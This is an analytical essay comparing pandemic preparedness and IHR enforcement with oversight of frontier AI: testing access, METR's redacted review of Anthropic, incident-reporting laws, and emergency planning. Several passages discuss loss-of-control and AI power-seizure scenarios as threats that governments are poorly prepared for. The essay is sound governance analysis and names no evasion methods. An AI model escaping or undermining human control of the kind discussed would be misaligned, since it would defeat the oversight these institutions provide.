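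Their pilot covered four kinds of threat: loss of control over AI, AI-assisted biological attacks, cyberattacks, and the use of AI to concentrate power. For each, they looked for scenarios covering every combination of three yes-or-no features, such as whether the harm was intended. They rated whether each government capability would help, whether it would be ready in time, and whether anything else could replace it. They found most capabilities would not be ready in time without preparation. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every strategy they tried, from avoiding side effects to preparing only for the worst cases.

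These results are tentative, because the team rated only 13 of 65 capabilities, did the rating itself, and scored each at most twice. The method is the best of these proposals for governments that do not know how to respond. It also gives them something to do before they agree on how likely a crisis is, which could have helped the divided committee of January 2020. But a government with all the right capabilities can still decide to wait, because the method does not oblige it to use them.

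AI institutions are *likely* to repeat the failure of February 2020. It has not happened yet, because no public body has formally raised an alarm about an AI system that governments then ignored. Gates's warning was a private opinion, and Anthropic's statement is less than a month old. But both causes the panel identified are present. Governments have not settled what they would do if they heard that a developer had crossed a dangerous threshold, and stopping a profitable model would have an immediate cost, while the harm would still be a forecast. The EU's power to restrict a model is a safeguard, but it depends on the Commission choosing to use it.

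## Could anyone enforce the rules?

WHO's emergency recommendations are optional, but most of the International Health Regulations is binding law. Governments often broke that law before and during COVID-19, and WHO had no way to punish them. Most AI institutions start from a weaker position because they have few binding rules to enforce.

### What states had promised

The regulations gave each state five years to build the capacity to detect, assess and report outbreaks, so for most states the deadline was June 2012. A state could get two more years by sending WHO a justification and a plan. In exceptional circumstances the director-general could grant another two, which put the last possible deadline in 2016.

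Under the 2005 text of WHO's regulations, a government must notify WHO of a possible emergency within 24 hours of assessing the event, not within 24 hours of a doctor seeing the first patient. A government that takes a long time over the assessment is therefore not clearly late. If it has too little information to decide, it may consult WHO but does not have to.

Governments must also respond when WHO hears about an outbreak from someone else, such as a journalist. WHO must ask the government concerned to confirm the report before acting on it. The government then has 24 hours to reply and send whatever information it has.

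The regulations also limit overreaction. A state may go further than WHO advises, but its measures must not restrict travel and trade more than a reasonably available alternative that would protect people equally well. *Clarifying IHR Article 43* (2020) treats such extra measures as an exercise of sovereignty that the regulations permit within limits.

### Missed deadlines and unreported restrictions

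By late 2014, 64 states had told WHO that they had built the required capacities. Another 81 had asked for a second extension, and 48 had not said where they stood. In 2018, two years after the last possible deadline, 182 states graded their own capacities in reports to WHO. About a third rated their ability to respond to an outbreak at one of the two lowest of five levels. The true share was probably higher, because governments were grading themselves.

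Many states also ignored the rules on reporting travel restrictions at the start of the pandemic. On 7 February 2020, WHO knew of 72 states that had restricted travel, but only 23 had reported doing so. The other 49 could not blame a lack of laboratories or money, since reporting only required sending a message.

It is harder to say whether the restrictions themselves were unlawful. WHO advised against them at the time, but the experts who later reviewed the regulations were more sympathetic. They said that a precautionary approach to travel could allow early action against a new pathogen, according to a Japanese research group's translation of their key messages, *IHR Review Committee の勧告(A74/9 Add.1)*. A government may therefore have been right to close its border and still have broken the rules by not explaining why.

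WHO could do little in either case. It could not fine anyone or send inspectors uninvited, though it could ask a state to reconsider a travel measure. If a government refused help with an outbreak, WHO could share what it knew with other governments when the risk was large enough to justify it. Otherwise it generally had to keep a state's notifications from other governments until it had declared an emergency, confirmed international spread, or found that control measures were likely to fail. States in a dispute could negotiate or ask the director-general to help, but arbitration bound only those that had agreed to it.

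### China in January 2020

WHO asked China on 1 January 2020 to confirm reports of pneumonia in Wuhan. Chinese officials replied on 3 January with details of 44 cases, about a day past the 24-hour limit. China's omissions from its reports over the next two weeks matter more than this delay. The regulations also require a state to keep sending "timely, accurate and sufficiently detailed" information.

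On 3 January the National Health Commission told laboratories not to publish findings about the virus without permission, and ordered those without authorisation to hand over or destroy their samples. A Chinese official later confirmed the order about samples and said it was for laboratory safety. The Associated Press reported that three government laboratories had decoded the virus's genome more than a week before a team of scientists published it on 11 January. For most of the first half of January, Wuhan's health commission announced no new cases.

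The main dispute is over when officials knew the virus was spreading between people. The Associated Press obtained documents showing that the head of the National Health Commission told provincial officials on 14 January that such spread was possible and that the situation was the most serious since SARS. The public heard about it six days later. At the end of the month, Chinese researchers reported that seven of the early confirmed patients were health workers who had fallen ill between 1 and 11 January. But the researchers established this afterwards, so it does not prove what officials knew on 11 January.

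The Chinese government maintains that it informed WHO openly and promptly, and regularly from 3 January. WHO's leaders publicly praised China's transparency that month, but WHO staff complained privately that they were not getting enough data, according to recordings obtained by the Associated Press. Public criticism might have cost WHO its access, since it needed an invitation for both the visit to Wuhan and the meeting in Beijing.

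The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response concluded in January 2021 that local and national authorities in China could have applied public health measures more forcefully in January 2020. WHO's *Report of the Review Committee* (2021), which examined how the International Health Regulations had worked, blames states in general for failing to meet their obligations, especially on preparedness, and says that this helped to prolong the emergency. Neither review ruled on whether China had broken the law, and no international tribunal has done so.

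The state of Missouri sued China in American courts, which threw out its claims about concealment because foreign governments are immune from most lawsuits, but allowed a claim that China had hoarded protective equipment. In 2025 a judge awarded Missouri about $24 billion. China did not take part in the case and rejects the judgment.

The origin of the virus is still unresolved, partly for the same reason. In June 2025 WHO's advisory group on origins reported that China had still not shared hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, or full information about animals in Wuhan's markets and work in the city's laboratories. WHO had asked for this information repeatedly and could do nothing more to get it.

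### Why the regulations had no penalties

Governments wrote the regulations, and few of them wanted an outside body to judge how they handled an outbreak at home. The regulations affirm each state's "sovereign right to legislate" on health. During SARS, governments had seen what a determined WHO director-general could do. In 2003 Gro Harlem Brundtland publicly criticised China for withholding information and advised travellers to avoid parts of the country, and Beijing dismissed its health minister that April. The 2005 regulations allowed WHO to use unofficial reports but required it to consult the government concerned first.

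Another argument against penalties, based on public health, was that governments already suffer for reporting outbreaks. After Peru reported cholera in 1991, other countries' bans on its food and a drop in tourism cost it an estimated $770 million. When South African scientists announced the omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, dozens of countries restricted flights from southern Africa within days. South Africa's government complained that the restrictions punished it for being good at sequencing viruses.

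Strictly, this is an argument against punishing countries that report, and a sanction could fall only on those that conceal. A simple calculation shows how large it would have to be. Suppose that reporting an outbreak costs a country L in lost trade, and that outsiders have a chance p of discovering it anyway. A country they catch hiding it loses L and pays a fine S as well. Hiding then costs p × (L + S) on average, and reporting is cheaper only if

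S > L × (1 − p) ÷ p

If L is $1 billion and p is 0.5, the fine has to exceed $1 billion, which no state would agree to pay. If p is 0.9, a fine of about $111 million is enough, so better detection can make most of the fine unnecessary. The calculation leaves out foreign help and the harm a neglected outbreak does at home, which also give states reasons to report.

It also assumes that the government decides once whether to report. A local official may withhold bad news for a week before the capital hears it, by which time the country's report is already late. A fine for lateness would then give the capital a reason to keep hiding the outbreak. Aviation has a partial answer. Since the 1970s, American pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty for them. An outbreak rule could similarly forgive late reports and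 punish only governments that never report.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes made the broader case for cooperation in *The New Sovereignty* (1995). They argued that states break treaties mostly because the text is vague or they lack the means to comply, so help and regular review achieve more than threats. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that treaties without penalties often look successful only because they ask states to do little more than they would have done anyway.

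The health regulations support both arguments. The missed capacity deadlines fit the first, because fining a poor country does not help it build laboratories faster. The unreported travel restrictions and China's conduct in January 2020 fit the second, because capable governments had strong reasons not to comply. China had built one of the world's largest disease-reporting systems after SARS but lacked the will to pass on what its officials learned.

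Reviewers also disagreed about whether to blame the rules or the states. The Independent Panel thought the regulations themselves slowed WHO down, and wanted member states to let WHO publish outbreak information without a government's approval and visit sites at short notice. In *Functioning of the International Health Regulations During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), the World Federation of Public Health Associations interprets the Review Committee's findings as blaming poor implementation more than poor design. The panel seems closer to the truth on January 2020, since WHO would have had to wait for an answer from Beijing even if it had implemented the rules perfectly. The committee has the better case on the capacity deadlines. Member states amended the regulations in 2024, but did not give WHO any power to punish violations.

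### Who can compel an AI company?

The British institute can't compel anyone to comply. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would require legislation. The European Union's AI Office does have enforcement powers, and the Commission can fine a developer that withholds documents, gives misleading answers or refuses access to a model for testing. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

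California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, with higher penalties for repeat violations, but its requirements don't begin until January 2027.

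| Body or law | What it can demand | Penalty for refusing | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WHO, under the IHR | Notification, and answers within 24 hours | None | In force since 2007 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Nothing; companies volunteer their models | None | Voluntary |
| CAISSI (CAISI until September 2026), in the US | Nothing; companies sign agreements | None | Voluntary |
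| EU AI Office | Documents and access to models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | Fining power began in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Published framework and incident reports | Up to $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published framework and incident reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Begins in January 2027 |

The formula for outbreaks also applies to companies if L is the cost of a delayed release or a scandal. At an even chance of discovery, a $1 million fine makes honesty cheaper only when the truth would cost the company less than $1 million. Even at a 90 per cent chance, the limit is only $9 million, which is very little for a developer that spends billions. The European fine in the example would make honesty cheaper when the truth would cost up to €1.2 billion. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers, which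 may discourage concealment more than its fines do because it raises the chance of discovery.

The AI Act lets the EU require access, but it mostly covers models that a company has already put on the European market. The British institute sees models before release when companies cooperate, but it can't require them to. A developer can also keep a risky model for its own research and never sell it in Europe. SB 53 goes a little further here, because it requires developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from such internal use.

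It is too soon to judge how any of these powers work in practice. By December 2026, the Commission had held the power to fine developers for only four months, and a regulator can have a power for years without daring to use it against a large company.

The British and American governments have been moving towards compulsory incident reporting. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, planned amendments that would tighten the requirement for critical infrastructure companies to report AI-related breaches (Butcher, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, 2026). The requirement would apply to a power company that suffers an attack, but not necessarily to the developer whose model carried it out. In the US, President Trump's AI task force announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models (Reuters, *US reverses course on Britain's testing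 of AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). Trump had repeatedly rejected binding safety requirements until then.

### The interruption of British testing

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to selected American organisations but not to the British institute. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model.

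The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed it. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the US government to give international partners access as quickly as possible. The UK institute's director, Henry de Zoete, publicly acknowledged that his staff did not have the model.

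The American government had security and national reasons for asking OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back models from British testers. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners received the models. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story, links this to the White House's wider worry about the cybersecurity risks of increasingly capable models. A senior official also told Politico that the companies were American and that the US had followed this policy for every new frontier model. The Russian newspaper Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) reports that President Trump had said "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models.

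The security reason is a serious one, because a model that is very good at finding software flaws could expose holes in government networks, and a government would want to repair its own before others learn of them. This makes most sense for Mythos 5.1, which few organisations had. It is much weaker for the three models launched on 22 September, since withholding a product from British officials protects little once a company is selling it. By then the institute had also lost the chance to find problems before customers did.

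Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models, which gives the security argument some indirect support. But if he is right, the weakness is in the companies' own security, and keeping models from an ally does not fix it.

For Britain, the main worry was that the institute's work depended on companies that another government could instruct. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take its access for granted, and want it to develop other work, such as setting requirements for private testing firms. Kommersant, citing Politico, reports that the companies raised no objection, although in the same month Anthropic's chief executive was calling on governments to slow frontier AI development.

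The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Narayan. Butcher reports that the reversal covers unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The gap before the reversal is usually given as 17 days, counted from Politico's report to the Telegraph's. It was probably longer, because Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 before Politico's report.

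In 2020 China broke at least one binding rule, the deadline for replying to WHO. No binding rule applied in this episode. The companies had never been obliged to give Britain access, and the White House only made a request. A British law would make it harder for a company to refuse, and all three companies have London offices that a regulator could reach. But the law would not settle what they should do if Washington told them to refuse and London told them to comply. Only an agreement between the two governments could do that, for example by fixing how many days US agencies have for their review before British testing begins.

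### Who decides what the public sees?

For its November assessment, METR had much better access to Anthropic than WHO had to Wuhan. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that between 12 August and 29 October, a team equal to about two and a half full-time staff held some fifteen interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment beyond free use of Anthropic's models. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic called the arrangement "employee-like access" and said it could not publish everything itself because some information could help malicious people or was commercially sensitive.

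METR was limited in what it could publish. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and METR had the right to tell readers when removals mattered to its findings. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The information METR saw but could not describe included estimates of progress in training methods and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

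This matters because the public evidence supports a wide range of estimates. METR's central estimate was that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. A score that combines many benchmarks gave 1.9 times, while other reasonable analyses of the same scores gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR therefore relied partly on evidence that readers cannot see to choose a figure near the middle. News stories such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) led with the doubling.

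The redactions also hid a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had told METR. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. In the private version, its best estimate of the speedup was just below two times, but it called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. That was nearly four months before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress.

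Anthropic argued that the removed information could help other developers move faster. If so, publishing it might increase the danger that METR was measuring, which is a better reason for redaction than embarrassment. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Nobody outside the arrangement can tell whether a redaction protects the public or the company, and the company makes that judgment itself.

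METR's position also resembles WHO's in January 2020. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and other work before METR had reached a conclusion, and METR could only report the cancellation. A company that allows such an evaluation is more open than most, and penalising it for its redactions could lead the others to refuse all evaluators, just as penalising countries that report outbreaks could discourage others from reporting them.

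Redaction does not always do this much damage. METR ran a pilot study of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. The November study examined how fast a company's research was advancing, which is what its competitors most want to know, so redaction may do the most damage on the question that matters most for a fast-moving danger.

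Unlike the METR arrangement, the health regulations list in advance the circumstances in which WHO may release a government's confidential information to other states. A similar list for AI could allow an evaluator to give its full evidence to a public body once a company had crossed one of its own thresholds, without publishing anything that would help competitors. SB 53 has a modest version of this, which lets developers redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or security but requires them to describe what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the full text for five years.

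AI institutions have already failed to enforce rules on sharing information. The British institute lost early access to new models at another government's request and had no legal remedy. METR's case counts for less because it is a private organisation, but it shows that even a cooperative company can decide how much of the evidence on its own risks other people may read. The EU AI Office may be the exception, if the Commission is willing to fine a large American company.

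## Did plans and exercises fit the threat that came?

Alarms and legal duties are of little use unless a government knows how to respond, so governments write plans in advance and hold exercises to test them. Britain had a national pandemic plan and rehearsed it for three days in 2016, but in March 2020 the government dropped it and improvised.

### A plan for coping with deaths

The Department of Health published the *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* in November 2011, and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland adopted it. When COVID-19 arrived, the strategy was still the UK's only plan for an outbreak of that size. The fullest account of it is the *Module 1 report* (2024) by Heather Hallett, a retired judge who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry. The inquiry can compel witnesses and departments to give evidence.

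The planners assumed that half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5 per cent of the sick would die, which would mean up to 837,500 deaths in Britain's 2020 population of 67 million. The government aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. Britain had recorded about 225,000 deaths involving COVID-19 by June 2023, so the planners had imagined something at least as deadly. But they had mostly planned how to manage those deaths and had made few plans to prevent them.

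Planners thought they almost certainly could not stop a new virus abroad or on arrival, and could not rely on local measures to "buy time". Healthy people were to carry on with their lives and follow voluntary advice. The government would hand out antiviral drugs, which it had stockpiled for about half the population, while it waited four to six months for a vaccine.

These plans are reasonable for influenza. Manufacturers make a new influenza vaccine every year, and people usually pass the virus on about three days after catching it, so officials rarely have time to trace their contacts. SARS patients mostly infected others after they had become visibly ill, which gave officials time to isolate them. COVID-19 was in between. It took about five days to pass from one person to the next, but many people spread it before they felt ill. Governments had no stockpiled drugs for it, and Britain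 gave its first dose of an approved vaccine 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

Officials believed that a country "ready for flu" was "ready for anything". Britain had a separate programme for rare, dangerous infections such as Ebola and MERS, which relied on isolation and contact tracing. But it was for small numbers of patients, and its four new centres for airborne diseases had eight beds between them. Nobody had planned for a disease that needed those methods on the scale of the influenza plan.

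The assumption that spread could not be stopped therefore determined what the UK government built. Minutes of its scientific advisers from 18 February 2020 record that Public Health England could handle five new cases a week, with about 160 contacts each. On 12 March the government stopped tracing contacts in the community. Eleven days later it ordered a lockdown without having guidelines for one, and the Treasury had no plan to support an economy whose workers had to stay at home.

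Matt Hancock, the health secretary at the time, told the Inquiry that the "flawed doctrine" of not trying to stop the virus was a much bigger error than preparing for influenza. He had an interest in blaming the plan, although he had been responsible for it since July 2018. The weak testing and tracing system still supports his claim.

It is less certain that a better plan would have contained the virus. South Korea and Taiwan at first contained it with testing, quarantine and early border controls that they had developed after MERS and SARS. But Britain had far more infected travellers. Louis du Plessis and colleagues, writing in *Science* in 2021, used virus genomes to identify more than a thousand separate introductions into the country during the first wave, mostly from elsewhere in Europe. Contact tracing like South Korea's might have slowed the epidemic without stopping it, which would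 still have given hospitals more time.

### Exercise Alice and Exercise Cygnus

British officials had discussed most of these measures four years earlier. In Exercise Alice, in February 2016, they imagined an outbreak of MERS, which is caused by a coronavirus. The imagined outbreak grew from three patients to 50 confirmed cases, with 650 possible contacts. The participants discussed South Korea's quarantine of about 17,000 people the year before, and whether Britain could use hotels to quarantine people.

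They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to expand testing, a briefing paper on South Korea and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department was supposed to assign the actions to people but never did. Its most senior official, Christopher Wormald, admitted to the Inquiry that some of them were only partly carried out. The department never finished the paper on South Korea or the quarantine comparison. In September 2020 it acknowledged that a better understanding of the Asian response might have helped it build up testing sooner.

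Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, involved more than 950 people from 13 government departments, the health services, prisons and local emergency groups. The scenario began in the seventh week of an influenza pandemic that would cause 200,000 to 400,000 excess deaths. Because it began so late, nobody could practise stopping the virus.

Cygnus still produced useful warnings. Its main finding was that Britain's preparedness was "currently not sufficient to cope with the extreme demands of a severe pandemic". Public Health England's *Exercise Cygnus Report* (2017) also found that organisations planned in isolation and that the national plan was scattered across many different documents. Participants doubted that care homes could look after the patients hospitals planned to send them. According to the National Audit Office, English hospitals discharged about 25,000 people to care homes in one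 month in spring 2020, many without a COVID-19 test.

Theresa May, then prime minister, chaired a ministerial committee on the findings in February 2017. It asked officials to consider more radical ways of slowing transmission, including encouraging people outside essential services to stay at home, and to plan for pandemics with different characteristics. Hallett found that the Pandemic Flu Readiness Board, which officials set up the next month, left all of this out of its work plan. The board was short of staff and did not meet for a year from November 2018, while much of the government was preparing to leave the European Union without a deal. It next met on 23 January 2020, the day China locked down Wuhan. The ministerial committee it reported to never met again after February 2017.

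Hancock said the board had reassured him because it seemed to show that everything was under control. So besides doing too little good, the board may have done some harm.

The government's account is more favourable. The Department of Health and Social Care's *About Exercise Cygnus* says that the government accepted all 22 recommendations and acted on every one. An official analysis released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) matches each lesson to some programme or routine activity. But the department's phrase "taken forward" can mean that work has only begun, and the two measures most relevant to COVID-19 had dropped out before the list of work was drawn up.

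Few outsiders knew enough about the exercises to object. Only eight of the 42 local resilience forums, which coordinate emergency services and councils, took part in Cygnus. The government published the Cygnus report in autumn 2020, after a leak to the *Guardian* and a legal challenge by a doctor, Moosa Qureshi. The Local Government Association did not hear of Exercise Alice until 2022. Its chief executive told the Inquiry that councils would have planned differently had they known that quarantine might be needed.

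### What the Inquiry recommended

Hallett concluded that Britain had "prepared for the wrong pandemic". She also called the institutions in charge "labyrinthine", and responsibility was so widely shared that it was hard to say who should have noticed an outdated plan. The third major fault was groupthink. Advisers had too little freedom to dissent and too few outsiders to challenge them, and ministers did not question the advice enough. Sally Davies, England's chief medical officer until 2019, could not recall any debate about including diseases other than influenza in the strategy.

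Hallett's ten recommendations included a single committee of senior ministers for emergencies that affect the whole country, and an end to the system in which one "lead department" prepares for each risk. Under that system a pandemic counted as a health problem, so the Treasury did not prepare for it. She also recommended that governments plan for several versions of each emergency instead of one worst case, use "red teams" of outsiders to attack their assumptions, and take advice from an independent body. They should hold a pandemic exercise at least every three years, and publish the findings within three months and an action plan within six.

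The British government has done some of this. The minister Dan Jarvis reported in Westminster Brief's *Future Pandemic Preparedness* (2025) that the Cabinet Office has taken a larger role in preparing for catastrophic risks. But the lead-department system survives, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Disease Control* (2025). By June 2025 the UK Government (2025) had marked as closed one of the Covid-19 Inquiry's recommendations, on regular reports to parliament. The Cabinet Office's *UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommendations* (2025) links to a public dashboard that tracks progress on the recommendations, and nothing comparable existed for Cygnus.

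### The American playbook

The American government had a broader plan than Britain's, covering new coronaviruses as well as influenza. After Ebola, the staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president, wrote a 69-page playbook for outbreaks of new diseases, finishing it in 2016. Politico made it public in March 2020. For each stage of an outbreak, it listed questions for officials to ask and decisions that might follow, such as whether hospitals had enough protective equipment and, if not, whether to release some from the national stockpile.

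The Trump administration did not follow the playbook. An official told Politico that newer plans had replaced it, and the White House pointed to its own preparations, including a large exercise in 2019. Politico reported that incoming officials had rehearsed a pandemic response with the outgoing Obama team in January 2017, but that about two-thirds of the Trump participants had since left. In 2018 the White House had merged the National Security Council's global health security office into another one, so no office was clearly responsible for the playbook anymore.

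The health department ran an exercise called Crimson Contagion from January to August 2019 with 19 federal agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists brought H7N9 influenza back from China, and it infected 110 million Americans and killed 586,000.

The exercise simulated a different virus from the one that came, but it revealed largely the same problems. Participants did not know which federal agency was in charge. States received confusing advice about closing schools. There were too few masks and ventilators, and American factories could not make enough more. The department's final report is dated January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first case. *The New York Times* published a draft of the report in March 2020, when these problems were already occurring in the actual pandemic.

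More time would have helped, but probably not enough. The mask shortage, for instance, had been known since 2009. The health department could describe these gaps, but it needed Congress to provide money and the White House to decide which agency would lead, and neither was obliged to respond.

### Assumptions and owners

British planners built influenza's characteristics into their strategy without treating them as choices, so officials had no occasion to revisit them. American planners avoided that mistake in their playbook, but nobody was responsible for using it. Exercises can expose a bad assumption only if their designers let participants test it. Cygnus could not have shown whether containment would work, because the scenario excluded containment.

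Choosing a broader set of scenarios is hard because recent events dominate planning. Mengesha and colleagues point out that 12 of the 15 national planning scenarios American officials drew up in the mid-2000s were about terrorism. Those scenarios shaped the list of emergency capabilities long after the threats had changed.

Plans made for influenza did help in some ways. The Readiness Board's draft influenza bill became the basis of the Coronavirus Act, which Parliament passed within a week in March 2020. Scientists had prepared a "sleeping" study of patients with a new infection and activated it in January 2020. American officials adapted an existing influenza plan for COVID-19 by mid-March. These preparations are useful in any pandemic.

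Influenza was also the largest predictable risk, and still is. Hallett agreed with two of her expert witnesses that nobody could reasonably expect Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale. Her criticism is fairer where the government had been told what was missing, as it had after Exercise Alice.

### Exercise Pegasus

The next British exercise, Pegasus, took place on three days in September and October 2025 and was the largest pandemic exercise the country had held. For the scenario, ministers chose a new enterovirus from a fictional island. Enteroviruses are usually mild but can cause meningitis or paralysis. The three days covered the virus's emergence, containment and mitigation, according to a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament (2025). Participants could therefore practise stopping the virus, which they could not do in Cygnus.

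The UK Government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaces the 2011 plan, already draws on early findings. According to National Health Executive, it includes services for mass testing and contact tracing, and a draft law for all types of pandemic. Officials are writing response plans by route of transmission instead of by disease, starting with viruses that spread through the air, according to NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus*.

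Publication has been slower. The third day of the exercise was 30 October 2025, so Hallett's three-month limit would have expired in January 2026. The government instead promised a full report in the winter of 2026, after a fourth phase on recovery planned for the summer. The report had apparently not appeared by early December.

| Exercise | Scenario | When outsiders could read the findings | What officials did with them |
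| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alice, UK, 2016 | MERS, 50 cases | After COVID-19 had struck | Assigned none of the 12 actions |
| Cygnus, UK, 2016 | Influenza, from week seven | Autumn 2020 | Set up a board that stopped meeting for a year |
| Crimson Contagion, US, 2019 | H7N9 influenza | March 2020, through a leak | Still writing the final report as COVID-19 spread |
| Pegasus, UK, 2025 | New enterovirus, from its emergence | Full report promised for winter 2026 | Used early findings in a new strategy |

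The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (2026) concluded in November that most British plans still deal with one emergency at a time, such as a power cut or a cyberattack. It judged them out of date because several emergencies could happen at once or set each other off. It also found dozens of committees, strategies and frameworks with "resilience" in their titles, most of them unconnected. These findings are close to those from Cygnus nine years earlier.

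### What AI testers look for

AI testing concentrates on a few dangers. The two leading institutes prioritize biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and the British one also studies loss of control. Companies' frameworks cover mostly the same dangers and usually include a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, covers weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and adds harmful manipulation.

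The list of dangers that AI companies track is broader than the influenza focus of pandemic plans, and there are good reasons for each item. But the list still depends on judgements about which dangers matter, and the companies disagree about some of them. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a dangerous capability in April 2025, and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework five months later.

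These tests mostly leave out several kinds of harm. Someone might use AI to seize power. Agents from different companies might interact in ways that no test of a single model would show, or thousands of firms might rely on one model that fails everywhere at once. The *International AI Safety Report* discusses some wider effects, such as those on jobs and human autonomy, but producing it does not involve running tests or preparing responses.

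Pre-deployment testing also relies on an assumption, much like the 2011 assumption about containment. Testing works best if the danger lies in one model that someone can still hold back. Once a developer has released a model's weights for anyone to download, nobody can recall them. A government that had planned only to find the danger before release would then have as little to fall back on as Britain did in March 2020.

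Groupthink is a risk too, because the field is small and researchers move between companies and institutes. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before he became the British institute's chief scientist, and Paul Christiano, the American institute's first head of safety, had also worked at OpenAI. The institutes need such people because few others know how to test these systems. But people who trained together probably worry about the same things, so Hallett's red teams would be useful here if they included some outsiders.

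### Plans and rehearsals for an AI emergency

Britain's register of national risks treats AI as a "chronic" risk, which builds up slowly, rather than an "acute" one, which could cause a sudden emergency. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the assessment behind the register also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks less likely than about once in 100,000 years. A sudden AI disaster is hard to put a number on, so it hardly appears. Influenza, by contrast, was at the top of the register and crowded out other diseases.

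The government also prepares by checking what it can do, rather than guessing what will happen. Its National Capabilities Assessment of 2026 covered 23 response capabilities, and outsiders challenged the results for the first time. But Mengesha and colleagues found that no body is responsible for working out which capabilities an AI emergency would need. In their pilot, existing institutions could partly handle biological and cyber emergencies, but were much less ready for loss of control or for someone using AI to seize power. Some loss-of-control scenarios needed 12 of the 13 capabilities rated in the pilot, with no substitute for any of the 12. If these tentative ratings are roughly right, the institutions are best prepared for the threats that most resemble older ones.

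The Government Office for Science has published five scenarios for AI in 2030 so that departments can test their policies against them (Aldane 2026, *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy*). Five scenarios are better than one, but Mengesha and colleagues object that these describe possible worlds without describing what the government would have to do in them.

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues noted that AI was missing from the US National Preparedness Report and recommended regular emergency drills. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, held two that year with AI companies, both on security incidents involving AI. In January 2025 it published a playbook based on them, which explains how companies and agencies can share information about such incidents. Sharing is voluntary, but CISA turned its exercises into a public document within months, which the health department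 had not done after Crimson Contagion.

Later exercises have been narrower. In July 2026, members of Congress rehearsed a Taiwan crisis in which China used AI-enabled cyberattacks against American infrastructure (DiMolfetta 2026, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*). The AI was a weapon in a familiar kind of conflict, and the legislators would not run the response in a real crisis.

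Senior leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers are practising for anger from the public and Washington after a disaster, according to Raw Story's *AI brass war-gaming political revolt after a ‘catastrophic’ event insiders call inevitable* (2026), which relays a report by Axios. They think the disaster would most likely be a cyberattack that knocks out a service such as banking or the internet. Firms in any industry prepare for scandals, and these companies may also have rehearsed how to contain the damage from the disaster itself. But if their leaders expect such an event, the governments that would have to respond need to know what they expect and why.

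No government appears to have published results from a national exercise on losing control of an AI system. Governments may have held secret exercises, and some secrecy is reasonable, since a report on weaknesses could help an attacker. But officials marked the Cygnus report as sensitive, and the Local Government Association and private care home providers could not learn from its findings before COVID-19. A government could keep the technical details secret and still publish the list of actions, along with who is responsible for each and by when.

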